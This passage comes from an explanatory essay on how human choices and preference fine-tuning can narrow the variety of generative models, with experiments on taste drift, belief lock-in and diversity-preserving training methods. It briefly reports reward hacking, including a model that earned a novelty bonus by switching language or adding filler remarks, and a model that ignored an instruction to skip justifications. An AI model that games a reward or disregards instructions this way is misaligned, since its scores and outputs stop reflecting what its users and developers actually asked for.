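Here *o*₀ is the reader's original opinion, and the three weights add up to 1. Suppose a reader's opinion starts at 0, and the reader gives equal weight to the original opinion and the new article. If every article takes the positive side, the opinion settles at 0.5. If the articles become balanced again, the opinion moves back towards 0.

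An anchor like this can limit how far the person's taste narrows without stopping the model from narrowing. In the lighthouse example, suppose *q* moves halfway each round towards the midpoint between the generator's share and 50%. The person will then never pick storms in more than 75% of mixed pairs. But the generator still ends up making only storms, because any lasting preference for them eventually eliminates suns. If the person later switched to a generator with varied output, their taste would recover, but the original generator would still make only storms.

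Boredom pushes taste away from whatever is common. Suppose *q* moves halfway towards the generator's share of suns instead of its share of storms. If the generator starts at 60% storms and the person starts out indifferent, after six rounds the generator makes 49% storms and the person picks them 50% of the time. Variety recovers because the person starts picking suns while the generator still makes plenty of them. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) builds a recommendation system around this kind of response, in which the reward from each option depends on past exposure to it.

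Tastes might also swing back and forth. In another model by Curmei and colleagues, people come to like content that is better than they expected, and their expectations then rise until the same content disappoints them. Simulated users became keen on one type of content, lost interest and moved on to another. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles, so they suggest checking for them in data from real systems.

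A steady supply of new items could also stop tastes from running to extremes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose interest in an item rose when they clicked on it and fell when they ignored it. Interest in any item that kept appearing eventually became extreme. Recommending items at random only slowed this down. Adding new items fast enough could prevent it, because the system could then limit how often each one appeared. An image generator constantly makes new pictures, but this helps only if people respond to each one as a new item. If liking one picture of a storm makes them like all pictures of storms, their interest in storms can still become extreme, because storms keep appearing.

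### Tastes that split

Similar menus can also make people's tastes diverge. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022), a person's taste moves towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Suppose a score of 1 means that a person's taste fits storms perfectly and −1 means the opposite. If two people start at 0.1 and −0.1 and see only storms, with a step size of 0.1, they reach 0.98 and −0.98 after 40 pictures.

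A recommendation system can avoid this by mixing items that pull a person's taste in different directions, so that the effects roughly cancel out. Dean and Morgenstern show how to calculate such a mix, but it requires a varied enough catalogue, which a generator that makes only storms couldn't supply.

If everyone's taste simply moves towards the output, differences between people disappear instead. Suppose half the users pick the storm from 80% of mixed pairs and the other half from 20%. On average they are indifferent, so a generator that starts at 60% storms follows the same path as in the first table. After six rounds it makes 87% storms, and both groups pick storms about 80% of the time. Wei and colleagues leave open whether groups would converge in their version. But their equation for groups implies that if the loop settles, every group that adapts at all must have the same taste,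 because each group's taste must equal the average output.

Users whose taste doesn't adapt can strongly influence both the model and the other users. If half the users always pick suns, the average chance of picking a storm can't exceed 50%, even if the other half come to love storms. The model's outputs therefore become mostly suns, and the users who do adapt come to prefer suns.

Developers also choose among outputs, and their taste may differ from the public's. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2025) study a loop in which a model's owner filters its outputs before the public does, with both tastes fixed. If the owner and the public share any favourite outputs, only those survive. If they share none, the researchers conclude that the owner decides what survives and the public can only choose within that. That conclusion assumes the next model learns directly from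 the owner's picks. If it learned from outputs that had passed both filters, and the choices were made from very large menus, the output with the highest total value to the owner and the public would win.

The paper also proves that no loop of this kind can have all three of these properties when the two sides have different favourites:

- It keeps some of each side's own favourites.
- It gives both sides equal influence.
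- It ends in the same place whatever the model made at the start.

The proof concerns loops in which the models' own outputs come to dominate the training data. For people whose tastes differ but don't change, *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* proves that enough reference data leads to a single end state, even when people choose from small menus.

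It also matters whether everyone uses the same model. In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024), creators and their audiences adapt to each other. If every user has some chance of seeing every creator, and neither side changes too fast, the system ends up with one style or two opposite ones. Showing each user only the most relevant creators can preserve more styles. If there are 20 creators and each user sees only the five closest to their taste, four separate groups can last indefinitely. Occasional random recommendations can therefore reduce variety in the long run.

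*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) reports a similar pattern, in which users' preferences become identical when recommendations are random and form groups when they are personalised. One shared generator might therefore make people's tastes more alike, while personal generators could preserve the differences between people but narrow each person's range. As with the Spotify podcasts, population totals might not show that narrowing. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) examines whether totals can look stable while individuals change a lot.

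### Beliefs that come back as evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a loop to beliefs. In the paper's model, people tell an AI adviser what they think, and the AI combines their views into an answer. They treat that answer as independent evidence even though it partly reflects their own opinion, which they therefore count twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence and passes it on to everyone.

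Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's view and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. With *n* people, the group is certain to settle on a false belief if

$$n\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people, lock-in occurs if both weights exceed 0.1. The result depends on the AI giving each person a weight that stays the same as the number of people grows. Under that assumption, lock-in looks almost inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users. If the AI instead averages their views, so that λ₁ is 1/*n*, the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to fall as groups grow.

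They also simulated 100 people and an AI authority, using the language model GPT-4.1-Nano for every role. On each of four political and social questions, the simulated people's opinions converged near one end of the range. This may reflect how GPT-4.1-Nano responds to an authority as much as how people do.

The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured how closely related the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over time, the messages became less diverse among GPT-4 users and more diverse among GPT-3.5 users. After each of three updates to the models, the trend in diversity turned downwards. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested that updates reduced diversity,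 but only two results were statistically significant.

The timing is suggestive, but an update might also change what people use a chatbot for. Someone who starts using it for one kind of homework will write about fewer topics even if their beliefs stay the same. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and recommend randomised experiments.

### Eight histories of the same songs

A large randomised experiment on music shows that early choices can affect which options become popular. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) used a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and the researchers randomly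 divided this group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts.

All songs started with zero downloads in every world, and the participants were similar, so any systematic difference between worlds had to come from early choices influencing later ones. Songs' market shares differed more between these worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no download counts. Popular songs were also further ahead of unpopular ones in all eight worlds than in that group. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of placing them randomly in a grid.

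Quality still mattered to a song's success. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's popularity among people who couldn't see download counts. They found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost anything could happen to the others. In the lighthouse example, an early lead might decide whether storms or snow scenes win if people like them about equally, but it would be less likely to make a garbled picture popular.

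The experiment isn't evidence that anyone's taste changed. Each person took part only once, and people may have used the counts to decide what to try without coming to like it more. In the second experiment, they may also have started at the top of the list. The outcome of a loop can therefore depend on its early history even if people's tastes stay the same and only the options they notice change.

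In *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers later tested whether false popularity could become real. They showed some of 12,207 new participants the songs' true popularity in reverse. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not last for the market as a whole. Every song remained available, so people could still find a good one near the bottom of the list. A generator retrained only on people's picks, however, would have made fewer and fewer songs like it.

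## Which lessons from interactive evolution carry over to preference fine-tuning?

In both interactive evolution and preference fine-tuning, small preferences compound through repeated selection. But researchers developed most of the advice about fatigue, merged votes, archives and novelty for people breeding pictures on a screen. Some of it applies more strongly to fine-tuning a shared model, and the rest applies less.

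### Where the two processes differ

An hour of breeding storms in Picbreeder changes the 15 pictures on one user's screen, but preference fine-tuning changes the weights behind every later answer, including answers to requests that nobody judged. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 prompts from real users. They used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards a response for scoring above the average of other responses to the same prompt. The model then averaged 2.08 meaningfully different answers per prompt on NoveltyBench, a benchmark of prompts with many good answers, down from 5.28 before training.

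The two methods also generate candidates differently. In interactive evolution, random mutation can turn a stormy picture into a foggy one even if no picture in the population has fog. A fine-tuned model samples candidates from its own probabilities, so it will almost never show the chooser a style it has almost stopped producing. But a user can often bring fog back by typing "in fog", whereas Biomorphs users could not request a form in words.

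A person breeding pictures sees the effect of each choice on the next screen, and getting bored with similar pictures can help keep variety in a single session. An annotator usually picks a response and moves on to an unrelated prompt, so that boredom has little chance to develop.

Many requests to a language model also have right answers, so variety is of little use for them. Slocum and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with a method that keeps more variety, described below, on two sets of mathematics problems. DPO did best on the easy and medium problems, but the more varied model did better on hard ones when given many attempts. On the hard problems in a school set, it matched in 84 attempts what DPO achieved in 128. We should therefore expect lessons about variety to apply to stories, pictures and hard problems, and much less to routine sums.

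### Tired annotators

In interactive evolution, the search stops when the person choosing gets tired and quits, but a preference dataset can keep growing because someone else takes over. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each comparison offered four responses, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons, for a total of about 270 responses. A normal session of interactive evolution involves a similar number of pictures, 200 to 400, although responses take longer to read than pictures take to view, and annotators may have spread the work over many days.

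The researchers paid the annotators by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. They also trained them, tested their attention and audited their written explanations. These checks can remove careless people, but someone can pass an attention test and still choose less carefully at the end of a shift.

Pooling people's choices cancels their errors unless those errors favor the same kind of output. Suppose annotators like storms and suns equally but stop paying attention in a fifth of comparisons. If they then click at random, the totals stay at about 50/50. The same happens if they always click on the left, as long as the program shuffles the pictures. But if they click on the more eye-catching picture, and that is always the storm, storms win 60% of comparisons. If β, the weight on staying close to the starting model, is 0.1, fine-tuning turns that 60% into 98% storms. Collecting ten times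 as much data would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

Pooling does protect against chance imbalances. In 100 comparisons by people with no preference, the chance that one style wins at least 55 is more than a third, and a 55/45 split is enough to make 88% of the model's outputs one style at the same β. With 10,000 comparisons, a split that uneven practically never happens.

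For text, many choosers seem to share the error of favoring longer answers. Prasann Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF in their experiments. Li and colleagues found a smaller effect. With GPT-4o as the judge, GRPO raised their model's win rate against a standard set of answers from 33% to 57%. After a correction for length, it rose from 32% to 49%, so about a third of the apparent improvement came from writing more.

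Fatigue doesn't affect a model judge, but its biases, such as the sensitivity to length and order described earlier, persist however many comparisons it makes. Pooling many annotators' choices also wouldn't remove typicality bias if most annotators share it. So an annotator stopping early matters less in preference fine-tuning than a user stopping early does in picture breeding, but shortcuts that many annotators take matter more.

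### Menus that leave people out

Quiroz and colleagues found that showing simulated users varied candidates helped them recover from bad picks. In preference fine-tuning, the candidates shown also limit what a model can learn about people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a response that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidates are secular, nobody can choose a religious response, and the dataset contains no sign that anyone wanted one.

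To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Two expressed opposite values, such as tradition and secular reasoning, or security and self-expression. A third was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. In every country, people's preferences spread widely over both dimensions. Then 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, and nearly all their answers leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. This comparison relies on a GPT-4o judge to place the models' answers, but the judge agreed with the known labels of the survey responses 80% to 91% of the time.

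Four responses drawn independently from one model included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time, and at least one that emphasised security 30% of the time. The researchers' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. When they did this by asking a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

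The researchers then tested whether models could learn the missing values from each kind of menu. A GPT-4o judge picked the response closest to a given value, and they trained models on its picks with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or GRPO. Models trained on independently drawn menus beat the originals on that value about half the time, no better than chance, even when the menus came from 21 different models. Models trained on negatively correlated menus from a single model beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time.

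The same judge made the choices and marked the results, so this tests whether the menus contain enough information but provides little evidence about real choosers. Whether the menus contain enough information is the question here, though, and the difference is large. I expect this lesson to transfer better than the others, because it depends on the menu and hardly at all on how the system makes its next candidates.

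### One reward or many

A single reward model merges people's votes, much as the Living Image Project did. A dataset that records who chose what at least makes it possible to avoid merging them. In Community Alignment, at least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

When pooled votes split 60/40, people may all have the same weak preference, or they may have firm preferences that differ. Researchers could tell which by asking the same people again. People with a 60/40 preference would repeat their own choice only 52% of the time, while people with firm preferences would always repeat it. Community Alignment has many choices per person, but mostly on different prompts, so researchers can at least check whether someone who prefers a religious answer about grief also prefers one about marriage.

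Collecting such data doesn't preserve variety by itself, because a developer who runs ordinary DPO on it still gets one set of weights that favours the majority. A developer can instead personalise the model by training or steering a separate version for each user. That protects variety across people, but it can reduce the variety each person sees.

Suppose 60% of users pick the storm in 70% of mixed pairs, and the other 40% pick the sun in 70% of them. Overall, users pick the storm 54% of the time. The table shows what the RLHF formula predicts for a model that starts with equal shares of each.

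| Model | Storms shown to storm-lovers | Storms shown to sun-lovers | Storms across all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model, β = 0.1 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Personal models, β = 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% | 60% |
| Personal models, β = 1 | 70% | 30% | 54% |

The pooled model keeps showing everyone some suns because the two groups' votes partly cancel. A personal model has no opposing votes, so it amplifies a mild preference until the alternative disappears. Storm-lovers who would have picked a sun three times in ten are no longer shown any. The randomised experiment on Spotify podcasts found the same pattern, with less variety for each listener and more across listeners.

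The last row of the table shows that a weaker setting can avoid this and preserve both kinds of variety, although it also removes fewer bad outputs. Another option is to reserve a place on the menu for something outside the user's usual taste, much as Deep Interactive Evolution added two random candidates to every round.

### Keeping old versions

Picbreeder kept every published picture, and anyone could start a new branch from any of them. The closest equivalent for a model is to save a checkpoint of its weights before each round of training. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can return to an old checkpoint and train it in a new direction, but users of a hosted chatbot depend on the company to keep old versions available.

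Developers can also restore some of a fine-tuned network's layers to their values from before fine-tuning. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that, on open-ended questions with many correct answers, this produced the highest diversity among the methods compared, with high accuracy, in three families of models. The choice of layers mattered, since restoring the same number at the beginning or end of the network worked less well. This suggests that the old variety survives in a recoverable form, but the tests compare models at one point in time and don't show what repeated rounds of restoring and retraining would do.

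The KL penalty is a more familiar way to use an old model. It penalizes the new model for moving away from the old one. *iADD* (2026) tested this when fine-tuning image generators. The penalty reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. But at the same reward, it gave less diversity than the paper's own method, which had no penalty. Staying close to an old model can therefore prevent some damage, but it isn't necessarily the best way to preserve diversity.

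People can return to a neglected style if they can choose from saved outputs. Using saved outputs as training data also slowed the loss of variety in the experiments by Briesch and colleagues, but didn't stop it. Reference data from outside the loop did better in the simulations described earlier, although a classifier or a formula, rather than a person, did the choosing.

*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* combines an archive with human judgments about what counts as different. People see three items and say which of two is more like the third. A small network learns from these judgments to place similar items close together. Its output defines the grid in which MAP-Elites keeps the best item of each kind. As the archive fills, the program collects more judgments and redraws the grid. *Diversity from Human Feedback*, also from 2023, proposed a similar method.

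Redrawing the grid seems to matter. In a test with a simulated robot arm, where a formula supplied the judgments, the method's final archive scored 56.4 out of 100 on a measure of quality and coverage. A version that learned the grid only once, from random early examples, scored 31.8.

*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* also tested the method on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, without changing its weights. The program searched for inputs that gave good and varied pictures, using a model trained on people's past judgments to judge the new pictures. The average distance between pictures was 0.517, compared with 0.405 when picking the best of the same number of random pictures, and the pictures matched the prompts slightly better. The distance result is partly circular, because the model that measured the distance had also guided the search. But 50 people also compared the two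 methods without knowing which pictures came from which. About 67% of their answers called the pictures from the search more diverse, compared with 25% for the random method, and they preferred the pictures from the search 58% to 32%.

This is good evidence that an archive can produce menus people like. But the people judged only the finished pictures, so we don't know what they would have chosen if they had steered the search round by round. Sfikas and colleagues studied repeated steering through an archive, but with artificial users.

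### Choosing the unusual winner

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) brings an idea similar to novelty search into fine-tuning by changing which pairs a model trains on. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, describe these steps:

1. Generate: the model writes a pool of responses to one prompt.
2. Score: a reward model or a rule scores each response.
3. Sort: the program forms a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. A setting called ρ fixes how much of the range of scores each group covers.
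4. Pair: it takes the most unusual response from the high group as the winner and the most ordinary one from the low group as the loser.
5. Train: the model trains on the pair with ordinary DPO.

Suppose the scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 20%. A standard pairing would choose the storm that scored 10. DivPO could choose a foggy lighthouse that scored 8.2, because everything above 8 counts as good enough. The program can measure how unusual a response is by how improbable it is for the model, how rare its words are, or how different another language model rates it.

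One experiment asked a Llama model to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and a job. Diversity was the number of different values divided by the number of valid answers. In online training, the model keeps generating new pools of answers as it learns, so the process is a fast version of the loop, with a formatting rule in place of the human chooser.

| Model | Average diversity | Valid answers |
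|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

DPO lost two thirds of the variety, even though every valid person the model generated earned the same reward and nobody had preferred one name to another. DivPO more than doubled the variety. But this version of DivPO directly favoured rare names, cities and jobs, and the test measured variety in those same attributes, so we would expect a large gain.

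Stories show more of a trade-off. When the model listed five words for a story, DivPO's lists with ρ at 30% were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, but the reward model's average score was 6.4% lower. The original model then turned the lists into full paragraphs. With ρ at 10%, these paragraphs scored higher than those it wrote from its own lists but used fewer different words. With ρ at 20% or more, they scored lower but used more. DivPO's vocabulary was also stranger. For the title "The Eyes of the World", DPO's lists often contained "witness" and "global", while DivPO's included "amulet" and "ennui". The reward model scored both sets equally, and nobody asked readers whether these words suggested better stories.

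### Multiplying quality by difference

In Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, a classifier groups responses to the same prompt that mean roughly the same thing. Each response's difference score is the share of the other responses that fall outside its group, and its reward is its quality multiplied by that score.

Suppose a storm has a quality of 9 and a foggy lighthouse 6. If storms make up a share *p* of a large group, a storm differs from a share 1 − *p* of the others, and a fog differs from a share *p*. Without a KL penalty, the mix stops changing when both earn the same reward:

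$$9(1-p) = 6p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.6$$

The model settles at 60% storms and 40% fogs, each with a reward of 3.6. If storms become more common, their reward falls, as it would with a chooser who gets bored. A garbled picture with a quality of 2 can get a reward of at most 2, however unusual it is, so the model doesn't produce it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would push the model towards producing only storms.

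The table gives the number of different answers on NoveltyBench and the length-corrected win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Different answers, 8B model | Win rate, 8B model | Different answers, 70B model | Win rate, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | – | – |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

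DARLING did best on both measures, which suggests that variety can help a model find better answers during training. The diversity result is not fully independent, because the researchers trained their classifier on the same human labels as the benchmark's classifier. Part of the gain came from a change to how GRPO scales rewards. Without that change, the smaller model gave only 3.35 different answers.

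The judges may also have missed a drawback. One prompt asked for a single suggestion of where to shop for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested three different shops in four answers, but each answer included a long justification despite the instruction.

### Giving variety its own weight

Soft preference learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, doesn't compare responses with each other. It splits the KL penalty into the two parts described earlier and gives each its own weight:

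$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_0)$$

A larger α favours varied outputs, and β controls how much the model prefers outputs that were likely before training. The best model is then

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

With equal starting shares and a 60/40 preference, α = 0.1 gives 98% storms, α = 0.2 gives 88%, and α = 1 gives 60%. A developer can therefore choose how strongly to amplify the majority preference by setting α.

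The drawback comes from the first factor. If β is 0.1 and α is 1, the starting model's probabilities are raised to the power 0.1, so a response that was 1,000 times less likely than another becomes only about half as likely. Some responses this unlikely are neglected good ideas, but others are nonsense, and only the reward separates them. At α = 0.2, the same response stays about 32 times less likely, which is safer. This fits the finding that quality was highest at intermediate values of α and declined at higher ones.

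The researchers compared their method, soft preference learning, with DPO at different sampling temperatures. They used three measures of quality and three of diversity, all scored by models or formulas. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off in all nine combinations, and in six of them it also beat every other sampling method they tried. It produced far less gibberish than high temperatures did, because it changes the probability of whole responses instead of making every token riskier.

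### Novelty that means nothing

A language model, like the distance method that Kowaliw and colleagues tested, can score well on a measure of difference without offering anything interesting. Li and colleagues replaced their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other response. On open-ended prompts, quality held up, but the number of different answers fell to 3.59, so much of the new variety was in the wording. On competition mathematics, the model often earned the bonus for unique sequences by switching language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Its accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for ordinary GRPO and 26.9% for DARLING.

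Methods from 2026 do more to prevent this. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives credit for difference only to responses above a quality threshold set for each prompt, and measures difference as the distance to the most similar alternative. It also subtracts points for excessive length, the wrong language and stray formatting, all tricks a model might learn. But it still measures semantic distance by default, so two good answers could earn credit for a difference that no reader cares about.

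*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warns that simply adding a diversity bonus can make a worse image generator optimal. Its alternative rewards increases in diversity from one step of image generation to the next, and is designed not to change which generator is best. It also caps the bonus to stop the generator from exploiting it. But if the best generator under the original reward makes only storms, it remains the best, and enough training could still lead to it.

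*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) replaces single scores with comparisons between responses and adds a reward for differences in meaning. In role-playing conversations, variety collapsed more slowly than with GRPO. Slower collapse helps if developers stop early, but it may only delay the problem in a loop with many rounds.

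A real difference between outputs can also be unwelcome. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) cautions that a distinct solution may be risky or costly even if it passes an automatic check. Someone who wants a lighthouse for a children's book may have no use for a frightening one, even if it is valid and original.

### Asking for several answers at once

In verbalized sampling, described earlier, the user asks a model for several responses with their probabilities. The user can also ask for unlikely responses, such as those with probabilities below 0.10, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that lower thresholds gave more variety. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct requests. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The basic version somewhat reduced quality, but less in larger models.

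*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) helps explain why this works. When asked to choose among options that should be equally likely, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, that option was over a million times as likely as the alternative, so doubling the sampling temperature from 1 to 2 would still leave odds of more than 1,000 to 1. Asking such a model for a list or a description avoids relying on its random choices.

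*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested whether the probabilities help on questions with many correct answers. It compared verbalized sampling with simply asking for all possible answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers covered by up to 100 responses.

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, in the user's message | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| The same, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
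| All answers, in the system prompt | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| The same, with probabilities (the original method) | 89.3% | 77.6% |

The system prompt holds the standing instructions that come before a user's message. For GPT-4o, moving the request there reduced coverage by more than asking for probabilities changed it in either direction. This is a partial failure to replicate the method's advantage over plain lists. It doesn't contradict the advantage over asking for one answer at a time, and it provides little evidence about stories.

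Results in other settings are mixed. *DIVERGE* (2026) reports that simply adding such prompts to systems that look up documents before answering worked poorly. *PopGen* (2026), which uses language models to invent varied behaviours for AI systems that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, found that the gains in diversity carried over. But asking for more ideas within the same conversation raised quality and reduced diversity, because later ideas stayed close to the themes of earlier ones. With a stronger model, this approach raised quality by 1.00 point and lowered diversity by 0.06. Generating extra candidates and then selecting among them raised quality by 0.57 and diversity by 0.04.

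When someone chooses repeatedly in one chat, the model's weights stay the same, but the conversation acts as a population that becomes less varied. Starting a new chat is then an easy way to start a separate branch.

More varied menus can also affect a later model if developers train it on the outputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics problems, then trained smaller models on them. Problems from direct requests lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks from 32.8% to 30.6%, while those from plain lists raised it to 34.3% and those from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%. The experiment had only one round of training and no human choices, but it shows how a prompt can slow or reverse a loss that would otherwise pass into the next model.

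### How the methods compare

| Method | Acts on | Measure of difference | Cost in quality | Exposure to meaningless novelty | Chooser in repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivPO | Model | Rare words, low probability or a model's opinion | Grows with ρ | High for rare words, limited by the score threshold | A formatting rule |
| DARLING | Model | Classifier trained on human labels | None according to model judges | Lower, if the classifier is good | A reward model |
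| Soft preference learning | Model | Entropy of whole responses | Grows with α | Nonsense becomes likelier at high α | None |
| Quality diversity through human feedback | Menu | Learned from judgments of similarity | None found | Lower, if the judgments fit new items | A model of human judgments |
| Verbalized sampling | Menu | The model's stated probabilities | Small drop in the basic version | Grows as the threshold falls | None |
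| Negatively correlated sampling | Menu | The model's idea of diverse values | Not the focus of the tests | Differences may be exaggerated | None |

None of these methods acts directly on the chooser. Annotator training and attention tests do, but only to make people's choices more reliable. Neither would show people kinds of pictures they had forgotten they liked.

In some of the tests, people compared finished sets of images, rated the variety of stories and jokes, or supplied the choices in Community Alignment. But none of these tests had people choose, receive outputs from a model trained on their choices, and then choose again. Such a test matters most for methods that change the model, because training would build any mistake in their measure of difference into the weights and affect the next menu. By contrast, a user who finds a varied menu annoying can ask for something else.
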